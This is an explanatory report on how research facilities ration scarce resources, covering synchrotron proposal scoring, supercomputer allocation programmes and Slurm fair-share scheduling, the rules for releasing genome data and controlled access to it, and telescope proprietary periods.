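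At NSLS-II, beamline staff judge whether an experiment is feasible before any outside scientist reads the proposal. The panel then gives 45% of the score to the importance of the work, 40% to the experimental plan and 15% to indirect benefits such as training or bringing in new kinds of users, according to NSLS-II's *Proposal Evaluation*. At ALS, four outside reviewers and two panel members score each proposal. ALS then awards time on each beamline in order of score until the time runs out, and the score of the last proposal to receive time is the cutoff.

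APS has a way to help proposals that narrowly miss. On its scale 1 is the best score, and reviewers rate the expected impact (45% of the total), the research plan (35%) and the need for this particular facility (20%). Suppose a proposal gets 3 for impact, 1 for its plan and 3 for need. Its score is

0.45 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.3.

Suppose a team's proposal to the Advanced Photon Source (APS) scores 2.3, where lower is better, and the beamline's cutoff is 2.0. The team gets no time, but APS "ages" the score, improving it by 0.2 for the next cycle. At 2.1 the proposal fails again, and APS improves the score to 1.9. If the cutoff is still 2.0, the team gets time in its third cycle, eight months after the first. The team must file a new request each cycle, as the APS's *Review Criteria for General User Proposals* explains, and its score returns to 2.3 once it has been given time.

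Ageing stops after two rounds, when it has lowered a proposal's score by 0.4, slightly less than the proposal would gain by moving up one grade for impact. A proposal that scored 2.5 would stop at 2.1 and never pass a cutoff of 2.0. The rule therefore helps only proposals near the cutoff, which may get in after a short wait. It probably does little scientific harm, because panels are bad at telling these proposals apart. But it creates no extra time, so an aged proposal that gets in may displace a new one with a better original score.

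ALS puts proposals that tie exactly at the cutoff in random order and awards time from the top of the list, which is a very narrow version of the partial lottery that Hatt recommended. If scores cluster around the cutoff at NSLS-II, its allocation panel may consider whether the applicant is new, and whether returning users came well prepared and published their earlier results. These considerations can conflict, since a newcomer has no record.

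An applicant who disputes a score at the Advanced Photon Source (APS) can appeal to its management, which may order another review but doesn't have to. Applicants at the Advanced Light Source write to the chair of the review panel instead. APS also lets beamline staff appeal within two working days, for example if the committee has given time to an experiment that the beamline cannot do. Losing an appeal matters less than it would at a telescope with one competition a year, because the proposal stays active and can compete again within months.

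### Large awards on the fastest machines

DOE's two leadership computing centres, at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, run the supercomputers Aurora and Frontier. Three programmes allocate the time on them. INCITE is the largest, followed by the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) and the centres' own discretionary programmes.

| Programme | Share of time | Size of award, in node-hours | Who decides | Evidence that the team is ready |
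|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Usually 500,000 to 2 million | Centre managers, guided by outside panels | Performance tests of the code the team will use |
| ALCC | 10–30% of each machine | About 680,000 on average in 2025–26 | DOE, guided by its own managers and outside reviewers | Planned runs, with an account of the benchmarks behind them |
| Discretionary | 10% | Up to thousands | Centre directors | Teams often use this time to gather it |

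*2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) gives the average INCITE award on Frontier for 2026 as 827,000 node-hours and values it at several million dollars. A node-hour is one hour's use of one machine in a cluster, and each machine in Frontier has four graphics processors. The average award is equivalent to using the whole supercomputer for about three and a half days.

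INCITE awards are expensive enough to justify a demanding application process. Applicants write up to 15 pages, and international panels assess the proposals over four months (INCITE, 2025). For the 2027 awards, teams had to apply by 15 June 2026 for computing time that starts in February. Scientific impact counts most, but INCITE also considers whether the project needs such a large machine. A typical project should use about 20% or more of some major resource, such as the processors, memory or network, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*.

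The readiness test checks whether the team can use the machine efficiently. Applicants have to show how their own code performs as they add nodes, preferably with runs on the same supercomputer. For example, a simulation that takes ten hours on 100 nodes would ideally take one hour on 1,000. If it takes an hour and a quarter, the code is only 80% as efficient at the larger scale. An award of 700,000 node-hours would then lose 140,000 to inefficiency, so it is worth measuring the code's efficiency before making the award.

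Newcomers can't run such tests without time on the machine, which they can get through the discretionary programmes. The centre directors consider requests all year and can award up to thousands of node-hours. Bykov (2025), in *INCITE Proposal Workshop*, told users to apply for this time at least two months before the INCITE deadline. A small award with little review thus lets users gather the evidence for a much larger one. It also limits how much machine time is wasted if the code runs badly.

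INCITE accepted 56 of 122 new proposals for 2026, or 46%, up from 41% the year before. It also accepted 19 of 20 renewals from projects that already have a multi-year award. These acceptance rates are far higher than Webb's, which is one proposal in 11. Requests were only 2.2 times the available time on Frontier and 1.8 times on Aurora. The readiness test probably helps keep these ratios low by discouraging unprepared teams from applying.

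Most of the rejected proposals were good. Berrill and colleagues report that reviewers found 88% of all proposals meritorious, or about 125, and INCITE made 75 awards. It seems to have dealt with the excess mainly by rejecting projects and not by shrinking them. Proposals requested about 1 million node-hours each on average, and the winners received about 920,000. (These figures add up hours on different machines, so they are rough.)

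INCITE reserves 10% of its time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years and have not led an INCITE project before. Panels judged 89% of their 2026 proposals meritorious, about the same share as for all proposals, but only 13 of the 37 succeeded, compared with about half of the other new proposals. Established teams may do better in the finer rankings or in the technical assessment. The early-career projects still received 16% of the time, more than the 10% reserved for them.

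ALCC is another route to large awards, though it looks like a middle tier. Like INCITE, it asks for a narrative of up to 15 pages, and in July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced over 38 million node-hours for 56 projects. It differs from INCITE in purpose, favouring risky work that bears directly on DOE's mission, projects that respond to national emergencies, and researchers new to these machines. Agency priorities count alongside the reviewers' comments in the final choice, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 offered an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora.

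### Four tiers at ACCESS

The NSF programme ACCESS has the clearest scale of review. Its *Prepare Requests* lists what each tier requires, and its *Use credits* gives the limits.

| Tier | Limit in credits | Description of the project | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | A summary | Outside the allocations committee |
| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | Outside the allocations committee |
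| Accelerate | 3 million | Three pages | A panel, outside the committee's main rounds |
| Maximize | Awards are not in credits | Up to ten pages, plus performance data | The allocations committee, twice a year |

A credit is worth about one hour on one processor core, and an hour on a graphics processor uses more credits. A graduate student can lead an Explore or Discover project with a letter from an adviser. Maximize applicants must justify every part of the request with calculations, and the committee can reject them for leaving out performance data or for not describing what other computers they can use. The next round opens on 15 December 2026, and successful projects start on 1 April 2027.

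A facility that reviews requests lightly at the start can still check on projects later. ACCESS releases half of a project's credits immediately and the other half after a progress report, according to its *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. A team that needs more can attach the same report to a request for a higher tier. Researchers can therefore start small and find out what they need, instead of padding an initial guess.

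ACCESS replaced XSEDE in 2022. XSEDE had a light "startup" route for newcomers and groups with modest needs, but larger requests went to an allocations committee. According to Jetstream2, a research cloud whose time ACCESS allocates, ACCESS extended the lighter approach to all requests under 3 million credits. ACCESS also lets researchers renew every type of allocation, which XSEDE did not. ACCESS's *Our Vision* lists among its aims a simpler, more efficient process and an easier start for newcomers, including teachers who want computing time for a class.

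A good argument for the change was that many of these researchers already had grants, so other reviewers had already approved their science and a long second application mostly added work. It is hard to say whether the change worked, because there seems to be no published comparison of how much the two systems' users accomplished with their computing time, or of how many hours went unused. An increase in users would not be enough to show that the change worked, since easier access should attract more users even if they do less with the machines. ACCESS is now cutting the Maximize competition to two rounds a year, which may be because fewer teams need the full review, but there could be other causes.

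### When a full review is worth its cost

All of these systems make the effort of review roughly proportional to the size of the request. The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Let *c* be the cost of full review for each award, counting the time that people spend writing and judging the proposals that fail. Let *g* be the fraction by which careful selection raises the scientific value of the time, and let *V* be what the time is worth. Full review pays for itself if

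*g* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose review costs $6,000 per award and increases the value of the awarded time by 10%. Review is then worthwhile for awards above $60,000. It would add $300,000 of value to a $3 million supercomputing award, but only $200 to a $2,000 award, a net loss of $5,800. The cost of review and the improvement it brings are both uncertain, but awards differ so much in size that it is often obvious whether review is worthwhile.

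But the calculation treats each award separately, and small awards can add up. A facility that gave 60% of its capacity to lightly reviewed projects would lose the benefit of careful selection for most of what it allocates. Limits on each mode's total share, such as the 10% for discretionary computing time, guard against this.

### Splitting and bundling

Under proportionate review, applicants can avoid the fuller review that large requests require by splitting them into small ones. A team that needs 4.5 million ACCESS credits should apply for a Maximize award, which involves a ten-page application and a wait of months. Without further rules, it could instead submit three one-page Discover requests for 1.5 million credits each.

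ACCESS prevents this by capping the total credits for any one grant at 3 million, the Accelerate limit, so the third request would fail. The rule is easy to enforce because staff can look up a grant by its number, but it favours well-funded groups. A researcher with five grants could in principle collect 15 million credits without committee review, while a researcher with one grant and an equally large project could not.

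Synchrotrons rely more on judgement. SSRL flags multiple proposals from members of the same team unless the projects are completely unrelated, and may combine them, limit their time or reject them. ALS may treat several proposals for similar science as one. It also bars members of an Approved Program from submitting general proposals for the beamline where they already have guaranteed time. Someone has to decide which proposals are similar, and a large laboratory with several independent scientists could reasonably object to the decision.

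Other rules discourage splitting a request without forbidding it. A rapid access proposal at APS covers one request in one cycle, and its score does not age, so a string of them is a poor substitute for a two-year proposal. Applicants to ALCC and the Maximize tier of ACCESS must disclose their computing time elsewhere, which makes it harder to collect the same hours from two agencies.

A minimum request size creates the opposite temptation, to combine small projects into one proposal. INCITE advises that requests below 20% of its average award may belong in another programme, so it also discourages "umbrella" proposals, which group separate projects under a broad theme with no clear connection between them. It welcomes a large joint proposal if the community agrees on a strategy and the management plan shows how the parts depend on each other. SSRL's block allocations allow the loose groupings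 that INCITE discourages, because their purpose is to make many short visits easier to schedule, while INCITE exists for work that only a very large machine can do.

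## How do supercomputing queues share machine time without judging the science?

More projects with awards may want to use a supercomputer at once than it can hold, so a batch queue determines whose work runs first. A user submits a job, which is a program with a request for hardware and a time limit, and software called the scheduler determines when each job starts. The sample job in UChicago DSI's *Submitting Batch Jobs (Slurm Examples)*, a guide to the cluster at the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute, requests one graphics processor for up to 12 hours.

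The Chicago cluster uses Slurm, a common scheduler. As SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* explains, Slurm scores each waiting job from 0 to 1 on several factors, multiplies each score by a weight the centre chose, and adds up the results. Jobs with higher totals generally start sooner, without anyone reading a proposal.

Chicago publishes the relative importance of its factors in UChicago DSI's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*.

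- Fair-share matters most. It lowers the priority of users who have recently used more than their share.
- Service class comes next. Users choose one of three classes, and the dearer ones get a boost.
- Waiting time has a moderate effect, so a job's priority rises as it sits in the queue.
- Ownership also has a moderate effect, because some labs have priority on machines set aside for them.
- Job size matters least, with a slight boost for small jobs.

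Centres differ in how they treat large jobs. Slurm favours them by default, but a centre can change this setting. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a DOE centre in Berkeley, charges half the normal rate for standard jobs that use at least 128 GPU nodes on its Perlmutter supercomputer, according to its *QOSes and Charges*. A 100-node job is therefore charged 100 node-hours per hour and a 128-node job only 64, so a team that needs 100 nodes would be charged less if it requested 128 and left 28 idle.

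Chicago's service classes let users buy better treatment with future priority.

| Class | Effect on fair-share | What can interrupt a job | Running jobs per user | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 hour counts as 1 | An interactive job | 24 | 12 hours on the main machines |
| Protected | 1 hour counts as 4 | Nothing | 1 | 2 hours |
| Interactive | 1 hour counts as 8 | Nothing | 1 | 4 hours |

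The interactive class is for people debugging a program at the keyboard, who would waste an afternoon if every test had to queue. The high charge and the limit of one job discourage people from running all their jobs in it.

### The fair-share formula

Slurm's classic formula for the fair-share score is

*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*),

where *U* is the user's portion of everyone's recent usage and *S* is the portion that the centre has assigned to them. Somebody who has run nothing scores 1, and somebody who has used exactly their share scores 0.5. University of Surrey's *Job priority and "Fairshare"* gives the same formula for a cluster in which research groups have invested.

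Suppose two users each have a 10% share. One has used 20% of the machine's recent time, so *U*/*S* is 2 and the score is 2^(−2), or 0.25. The other has used 5%, so *U*/*S* is 0.5 and the score is about 0.71.

How much this matters depends on the weights. In one of SchedMD's sample configurations, fair-share has a weight of 10,000 and waiting time has a weight of 1,000. A job gets the full 1,000 points for waiting only after two weeks in the queue. The light user's job starts about 4,600 points ahead, so the heavy user's job can't catch up by waiting. It will run when the light user has nothing queued or when the heavy user's past usage has faded enough.

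Past usage loses half its weight every two days at Chicago and every 14 days on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer studied in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026). If somebody ran 200 GPU-hours a week ago, about 18 would still count under Chicago's rule and 141 under Jean Zay's. With a short half-life, a heavy week before a deadline soon stops counting much against a user, but someone can also dominate the machine every other week with little penalty.

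Credit for light use also decays, so a team that holds back in March will not gain much priority for a busy September, according to NeSI's *Fair Share*, a guide for researchers in New Zealand.

In its fair-share system, the Swedish centre NSC assigns shares to projects, not people, by dividing each project's monthly award by the machine's monthly capacity. An award of 100,000 core-hours a month on a machine that can supply 43.5 million is a share of about 0.23%. Experts can thus judge the science once, when they make the award, and the scheduler applies their decision thousands of times as it orders the queue.

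Since version 19.05, Slurm's default method has been Fair Tree, which ranks accounts, such as research groups, before ranking the users within them (SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes the calculation). A student who has used almost no machine time can therefore rank low because a labmate has used a lot.

Under either method, a user far over their share can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise sit idle. A fixed quota doesn't allow this. *DeepShare* (2026) examines a university cluster of 219 GPUs that gave 12 groups fixed monthly quotas, and finds jobs stuck behind exhausted quotas while average GPU compute use was only 19.8%. Some of the unused capacity probably came from running jobs that barely used their GPUs, so a better queue could not recover all of it.

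### Gaps, time limits and interruptions

Running jobs strictly in order of priority would waste a lot of machine time. If six of a cluster's eight GPUs are busy for another five hours and the job at the head of the queue needs all eight, the two free GPUs would sit idle until the others finish. With backfill, the scheduler reserves all eight GPUs for the large job in five hours' time and meanwhile uses the free GPUs for any job that will finish before then. A two-GPU job with a four-hour limit can start at once without delaying anybody.

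Backfill depends on the time limits that users supply, and those are often badly wrong. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, analysed 7,399 jobs from ten days in autumn 2024 on a Princeton cluster with 319 GPUs. Only about 20% of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual running time. Users have good reason to request too much time, because the scheduler stops a job that reaches its limit. But a job that needs three hours and requests six cannot use a five-hour gap. About a third of the Princeton jobs did hit their limits, some on purpose, since a program that saves its progress can continue in another job.

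Centres also limit how long a job can run (48 hours for most jobs on Perlmutter) so that nobody can hold a large part of the machine for weeks.

Preemption means interrupting a running job to make room for a more urgent one. Chicago's guide gives the example of a 12-hour training run that starts at 6 p.m. At 11:47 p.m. an interactive user needs the GPU, so Slurm gives the training program five minutes' warning to save a checkpoint, a file from which it can resume. Slurm then returns the job to the queue and restarts it when a GPU is free. The run's owner loses little except time in the queue if the program saved a checkpoint, but nearly six hours of computing if it didn't.

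NERSC charges less for jobs it may interrupt and more for jobs it moves towards the front of the queue. Ten hours on one Perlmutter GPU node are charged as 10 node-hours in the regular class. In the preemptible class they are charged as 4, because the first two hours are guaranteed and charged at the full rate, and the rest are charged at a quarter of it. In the premium class they are charged as 20, or 40 if the project already uses that class heavily. This system seems sensible for a shared GPU cluster, since much AI training can save its progress before an interruption, while someone debugging code needs a machine promptly.

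### Why a full machine means a long wait

An operator wants a machine to be busy all the time, but queues grow very quickly as it approaches that point. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a job starts is

*r*/(1 − *r*) × the average job length,

where *r* is utilisation, the fraction of time that the machine is busy. At 80% the wait is 4 times the average job, and at 95% it is 19 times.

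This is because a nearly full machine has little spare capacity to recover from a busy spell. Suppose a rush of submissions leaves ten hours of work waiting. At 80% utilisation, each hour brings 48 minutes of new work on average, so the backlog shrinks by 12 minutes an hour and clears in about 50 hours. At 95%, it shrinks by three minutes an hour and takes about 200 hours to clear.

In this model, the machine runs one job at a time in order of arrival, jobs arrive independently and at random, no one withdraws a waiting job, and job lengths vary widely, following an exponential distribution. If every job had the same length, the waits would be half as long.

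The assumption that jobs run one at a time makes the biggest difference. In a 100-GPU cluster running single-GPU jobs, GPUs come free all the time, so the standard extension of the model to 100 GPUs gives much shorter waits, shown here for jobs that average four hours.

| Utilisation | Average wait if each job fills the machine | Average wait for one of 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 hours | 14 seconds |
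| 90% | 36 hours | 5 minutes |
| 95% | 76 hours | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 396 hours | 3.5 hours |

Waits climb steeply in both columns, but they are longer for jobs that need more of the machine. A centre that serves mostly small jobs can run very full before its users wait long. If it also runs jobs that fill the machine, it has to leave more of the machine idle or make those users wait for days.

### Measured waits

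Some research machines do run at utilisation levels where the model predicts long waits. ALCF (2025) reported that Polaris, a GPU machine at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, had 94.7% utilisation in 2024. NERSC's *Perlmutter Utilization* (2026), an informal analysis of job records from January to May 2026, puts Perlmutter's average at 82.7%, or 89.0% with a different count of the available nodes. In the simplest model, the average wait is 4.8 job lengths at 82.7% and 8.1 at 89.0%, so the predicted wait depends on how available nodes are counted.

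At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs requesting a single GPU and two days for jobs requesting several. About 95% of jobs requested just one, perhaps partly because users had learned that larger requests wait longer.

Yet average compute use across Princeton's GPU cluster was only 29%, and half of the single-GPU jobs averaged below 5%. A reserved GPU is unavailable to other users even when it is doing almost nothing, so the *r* in the formula has to count reserved time. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest running several light jobs on one GPU, which could shorten the queue without new hardware. The jobs would need protection from each other, though, because one that runs out of memory can disrupt the others.

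Garénaux and Bodin analysed two weeks of jobs on the Jean Zay supercomputer, one in October 2025 and one in March 2026, with 65,000 and 80,000 jobs after cleaning. Much of the waiting came from users who submitted large batches of identical jobs, many of which queued behind one another. Fewer than 150 batches, each with over 100 jobs, contained more than half of all jobs. Most users hardly waited by comparison, and 80% of all users accounted for less than 10% of the total waiting time.

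A limit on running jobs can produce this pattern even on an empty machine. At Chicago, a user who submits 200 four-hour jobs can run only 24 at once, so the last eight start 32 hours after the first. Garénaux and Bodin suspect that Jean Zay has a similar limit. They doubt that fair-share explains the waits, because its 14-day memory is too long to produce a penalty that disappears between batches.

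They then removed the large batches in which waits rose steadily from job to job. Of the remaining jobs, 60% in October and 51% in March started within 45 seconds. Even on the newest GPUs, Nvidia H100s, 41% started that quickly in October, when those machines were over 90% full on average. These figures may somewhat overstate how often jobs start quickly, because some of the removed jobs would also have had to wait for other users' jobs.

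Jobs tended to wait longer when machines were fuller, but the pattern was uneven. In October, one group of older GPUs was 61% full on average when jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived, and 89% full when jobs that waited longer arrived. In March the difference on those GPUs disappeared, while a gap of seven percentage points appeared on the H100s. Two weeks of data are not enough to predict how long a job will wait at a given level of use.

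### Taking back unused hours

Fair-share scheduling only reorders the jobs that projects submit, so many centres also take back the hours they leave unused.

Projects vary widely in how much of their awards they use. On 1 October 2024, 39.7% of NERSC's projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their original GPU award by the end of the year, and another 23.9% had already used that much, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. NERSC takes time from projects that fall behind and returns it to DOE programme managers, who can give it to other projects. In its first cut that year, NERSC (2024) took half of each project's shortfall. For example, a project with a 10,000-hour award that should have used 2,500 hours by then but had used 1,000 lost 750 hours.

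NERSC measures underuse against a quarterly plan that applicants submit, so a team that expects its data in the summer can say so in advance. The French centre TGCC assumes steady use. Each month it compares large projects with an even daily pace, warns those at least 30 days behind, and takes 30 days' worth of hours from those more than 60 days behind, according to CEA's *Project accounting*. This rule is simpler but suits irregular research less well, although projects can request an exemption. Argonne's staff decide each case with the project's leaders, within the limits in ALCF's *Pullback Policy*.

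Projects that use up their allocation early can keep running jobs at both NERSC and TGCC. NERSC runs these jobs free of charge at the lowest priority. TGCC runs them only when no project still within its budget is waiting for the same resources, and it closes many projects once they have used 125% of their award. This takes very little time from other users, because the machines would otherwise sit idle.

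### Importance and identity

A job request doesn't indicate whether the work matters. The scheduler has no basis for distinguishing a simulation that could settle a scientific dispute from a run that repeats an earlier mistake if both need the same hardware for the same time. At Princeton, 2.8% of reserved GPU time went to jobs that never used their GPUs.

Charging more hours for higher priority lets users signal urgency. NERSC created its premium class for unexpected scientific emergencies and wants it to account for at most 10% of usage, according to NERSC's *Resource Usage Policies*. The charge rate doubles once a project has spent 20% of its award on premium jobs. But users' willingness to spend hours also depends on how many they have left. A project with a large balance about to expire loses nothing by running trivial work at the premium rate, while a small project with an urgent result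 may not have enough hours for a premium job.

A scheduler also can't detect when two accounts belong to the same person. Suppose ten users have equal shares and one of them has used 20% of the recent time, for a score of 0.25. If that person had split the work evenly between two accounts, there would be 11 accounts, and each account's share would fall from 10% to about 9.1%. Each of the person's accounts would score 2^(−1.1), or about 0.47. The second account would also double any limit on how many jobs the person could run at once.

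Giving shares to projects removes most of this advantage, because extra accounts inside a project draw on the same share. It does not help when one person belongs to several projects. At NERSC, a user whose project has run out of time can charge jobs to another of their projects that has time left. That is legitimate if the work belongs to the second project, but the scheduler cannot check whether it does. There seems to be no published count of how often people charge the wrong project, and centres have to rely on project leaders, who control their members' quotas, to notice it.

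## How do genome databases and telescope archives get researchers to share?

Genome databases don't have to ration copies, but they have two other problems. Scientists may want to hold back their data until they have published on it, which is also a problem for telescope archives. The second problem, which telescope archives don't have, is that the people whose DNA is in the database may not want strangers to see it.

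Before the Human Genome Project, successful biologists held on to their data for as long as they could, David Haussler of the University of California, Santa Cruz recalls in Powell's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (2021). The project, which began in 1990 and aimed to read all three billion letters of human DNA, divided its work among laboratories in several countries, and hoarding data would have derailed it.

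### Rules for releasing genome data

Scientists and funders have since agreed on three sets of rules, each named after the place where they met, and journals have a separate rule.

| Rule | Who has to release data | Deadline | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, 1996 | Publicly funded centres that sequence human DNA on a large scale | Finished sequence at once, partial sequence as soon as possible | The centre's next grant review |
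| Fort Lauderdale, 2003 | Projects whose main purpose is to create data for everyone | At once, after quality checks | Conditions in the grant |
| Toronto, 2009 | Large reference projects in biology and medicine | Before publication | Conditions in the grant, and review of data-sharing plans |
| Accession numbers | Anyone publishing a paper on new sequences | By publication | The journal can refuse the paper |

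The Bermuda text is less strict than the 24-hour rule it is known as. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, participants noted only that "some centres" would release longer stretches of partial sequence every day. Daily release became compulsory when funders wrote it into formal policies, which they had done by early 1998 (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*). The earlier US policy had allowed six months before release. The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that centres expected breaking the rule to count against them in future grant reviews. That was probably a strong threat, because large sequencing centres depended on a few funders.

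A second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, rationed the exclusive right to sequence a particular region. A centre could claim a region for at most a year, and its claims could total up to about three times the sequence it had released in the previous year. A centre that had released 10 million letters could reserve about 30 million. This gave centres a selfish reason to release data and stopped slow ones from reserving regions they would not reach.

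By 2003 outsiders were analysing data that the producers had not yet written about. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) describes how about 40 scientists, database managers and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and divided the duties among funders, producers and users. They agreed that funders should require free release and pay producers to make the first analyses. Producers should release data immediately and publish a citable description of their plans. Users should cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing the first big paper.

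Nobody could enforce the users' part of the agreement. The attendees wanted no restrictions on data use and accepted that some users would behave badly. Scientists then spent years debating whether data producers had a tacit right to publish first, according to Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement*.

The Toronto meeting offered data producers a smaller but clearer claim to publish first. They may ask others to wait, ideally for no more than a year, but only before publishing "global" analyses of the whole dataset. They should announce their plans in a citable "marker paper". Suppose a laboratory releases the genomes of 500 tomato plants and announces that it will compare all of them. A group that studies one ripening gene can publish straight away if it cites the data. A rival that wants to compare all 500 should talk to the laboratory first, and the two might publish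 together. Projects that test a single hypothesis can keep their data until they publish.

Attendees at the Toronto meeting reported that papers by outsiders had rarely affected what the data producers later published. This is some reassurance about early release, although the meeting was held to promote it.

Many journals will not publish a paper on new sequences without an accession number, which identifies a sequence's record in a public database. Researchers get the number by depositing the sequence in GenBank, the US database, or in one of its partners in Europe and Japan. Editors can demand the number while the researcher is waiting to be published, so the rule needs no inspectors. But it has no effect on data that never lead to a paper. The number also shows only that somebody deposited a file, which may be incomplete or badly labelled.

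Funders still disagree about when researchers must share their data. Some require immediate release, while others let researchers keep data private until they publish their first paper on it, according to *Toward Unrestricted Use of Public Genomic Data* (2019).

### Genes that a company sequenced first

Releasing data early seems to have helped other scientists quickly. Before the Human Genome Project published its draft in 2001, researchers had used its data to publish new information on 30 disease genes. But they might have made some of these discoveries anyway, so better evidence comes from a case where some genes were free to use and others were not.

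Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome faster than the public project. It published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. For up to two years, Celera controlled the only sequences of 1,682 genes.

Celera's terms were fairly generous to academics. Anyone could look at the sequences, and researchers could use them for non-commercial work and publish the results. But nobody could redistribute them, and a company that wanted to use them for a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, even though they could expect to get it free by 2003.

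Heidi Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. The last column below shows the gap after she adjusted for the number of papers published about each gene between 1970 and 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes | Adjusted gap, relative to the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
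| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

Adjusting for earlier papers matters because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. The adjustment removes more than half of the raw gap in publications. Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development by 20–30% overall, which is a fair summary of four rather different numbers.

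Past papers are an imperfect measure of a gene's promise, so she ran two more tests. In one, she followed the same genes over time. After a Celera gene entered the public domain, scientists published about 0.11 more papers on it a year, nearly half the average of 0.24 papers a year across all genes.

The other test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar numbers of papers before 2001, so which genes waited the extra year was close to random. Publication rates soon converged, but the genes that waited longer remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through 2009, when the data end. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restriction and never making it up, but they are not precise enough to prove it, since the gap was statistically significant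 at the usual 5% level only in 2007 and 2008.

Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead, in which case the total loss to science was smaller than the loss on those genes. The results also don't mean that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers thought competition from Celera sped up the public project, and if so, research on all genes began earlier.

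The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of restriction. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research, possibly because a patent leaves the sequence available to read and copy, whereas Celera's contracts limited who could pass the data on. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether Celera's terms let her share the data with her own graduate students. Unclear terms can deter researchers even from uses the owner would have allowed.

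### Controlled access to people's data

The public project sequenced DNA from anonymous donors to produce one reference genome. Later studies link the DNA of thousands of people to their medical histories, and such detailed records can identify someone even without a name. Databases therefore offer much of this material under controlled access, which means only approved people can use it, and only for approved purposes.

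The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). NIH expects scientists it funds to deposit large-scale human genomic data there or in a similar repository, and their institution must certify that the data are suitable for sharing. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* describes most of the steps that anyone who wants to use the data must follow.

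1. A senior researcher opens an account, selects datasets and describes the planned work.
2. An official who can sign on behalf of the researcher's institution reviews and co-signs the request. Both accept an agreement that sets general terms and any special limits on each dataset.
3. A data access committee at NIH decides whether the proposed use is permitted.
4. The researcher downloads the data to a secure computer system or analyses them on a platform that NIH hosts.
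5. Approval lasts a year, and a researcher who wants to renew it must report on the work.

A data access committee mainly checks whether a proposed study fits what participants consented to, since NIH treats that consent as the basis for sharing their data. If volunteers agreed only to research on heart disease, the committee should refuse a study of schizophrenia, however brilliant, and approve even a mediocre study of heart attacks. Unlike a telescope panel, it doesn't rank proposals, because approving one leaves just as much data for the next.

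The process is still slow. Approval often takes two to six months and can take another week or more to reach the platform where the researcher will work, according to *Understanding Access*, a guide to NIH's BioData Catalyst cloud platform. The wait depends on the researcher's institution as well as on NIH, and is longer if a dataset also requires approval from a local ethics board. Hiring more reviewers could shorten this wait, but not the wait for a telescope.

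Institutions do much of the enforcement. According to the University of Washington's *How to request datasets from dbGaP and other federal repositories*, researchers there must complete security training and consult the authorised IT director for the computer system they plan to use. Relying on institutions gives NIH somebody to hold responsible if a student leaves files on an unprotected laptop. It also excludes researchers with no institution willing to sign for them, and is probably hardest on small colleges without specialised IT staff.

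NIH tightened its data-access rules in 2025. New terms and a stricter security standard took effect on 25 January, and in April it barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data. The April rule excludes institutions by location, regardless of their security or the quality of their science. The Bermuda rules, by contrast, put human sequence data in the public domain.

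NIH can cut off a researcher who breaks the terms of access, but it cannot recall downloaded files, which may already be on several computers. Genomics has therefore been moving towards "data visiting", in which researchers run their software where the data is stored. The operator can then record what they run, restrict what they take out and close an account immediately. Similar controls might suit a closed AI model whose owner does not want copies to circulate.

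UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers, originally let approved teams download data but now directs them to a cloud platform. Applicants must propose health-related research in the public interest, sign an agreement and pay an access fee, whereas dbGaP does not charge for data. UK Biobank also expects teams to return their results so that others can build on them.

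Users of a platform usually pay for the computing, may not find the software they want, and can't easily combine the data with a dataset held elsewhere. Monitoring mainly makes it harder to take a whole dataset away unnoticed. Volunteers still face some risk, because an approved user can misuse what is on the screen.

### A telescope team's year alone with its data

Observatories hardly need to persuade astronomers to deposit data, because the observations go into the observatories' own archives. The archives make them public on a set date, whether or not the astronomers are ready, so only the choice of date is open to dispute.

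Researchers on most James Webb Space Telescope programmes get exclusive access to their data for 12 months after the archive receives it, counted separately for each visit to a target. The European Southern Observatory also typically allows a year, but it gives no exclusive access to raw data from its public surveys, according to *The ESO Science Archive* (2022).

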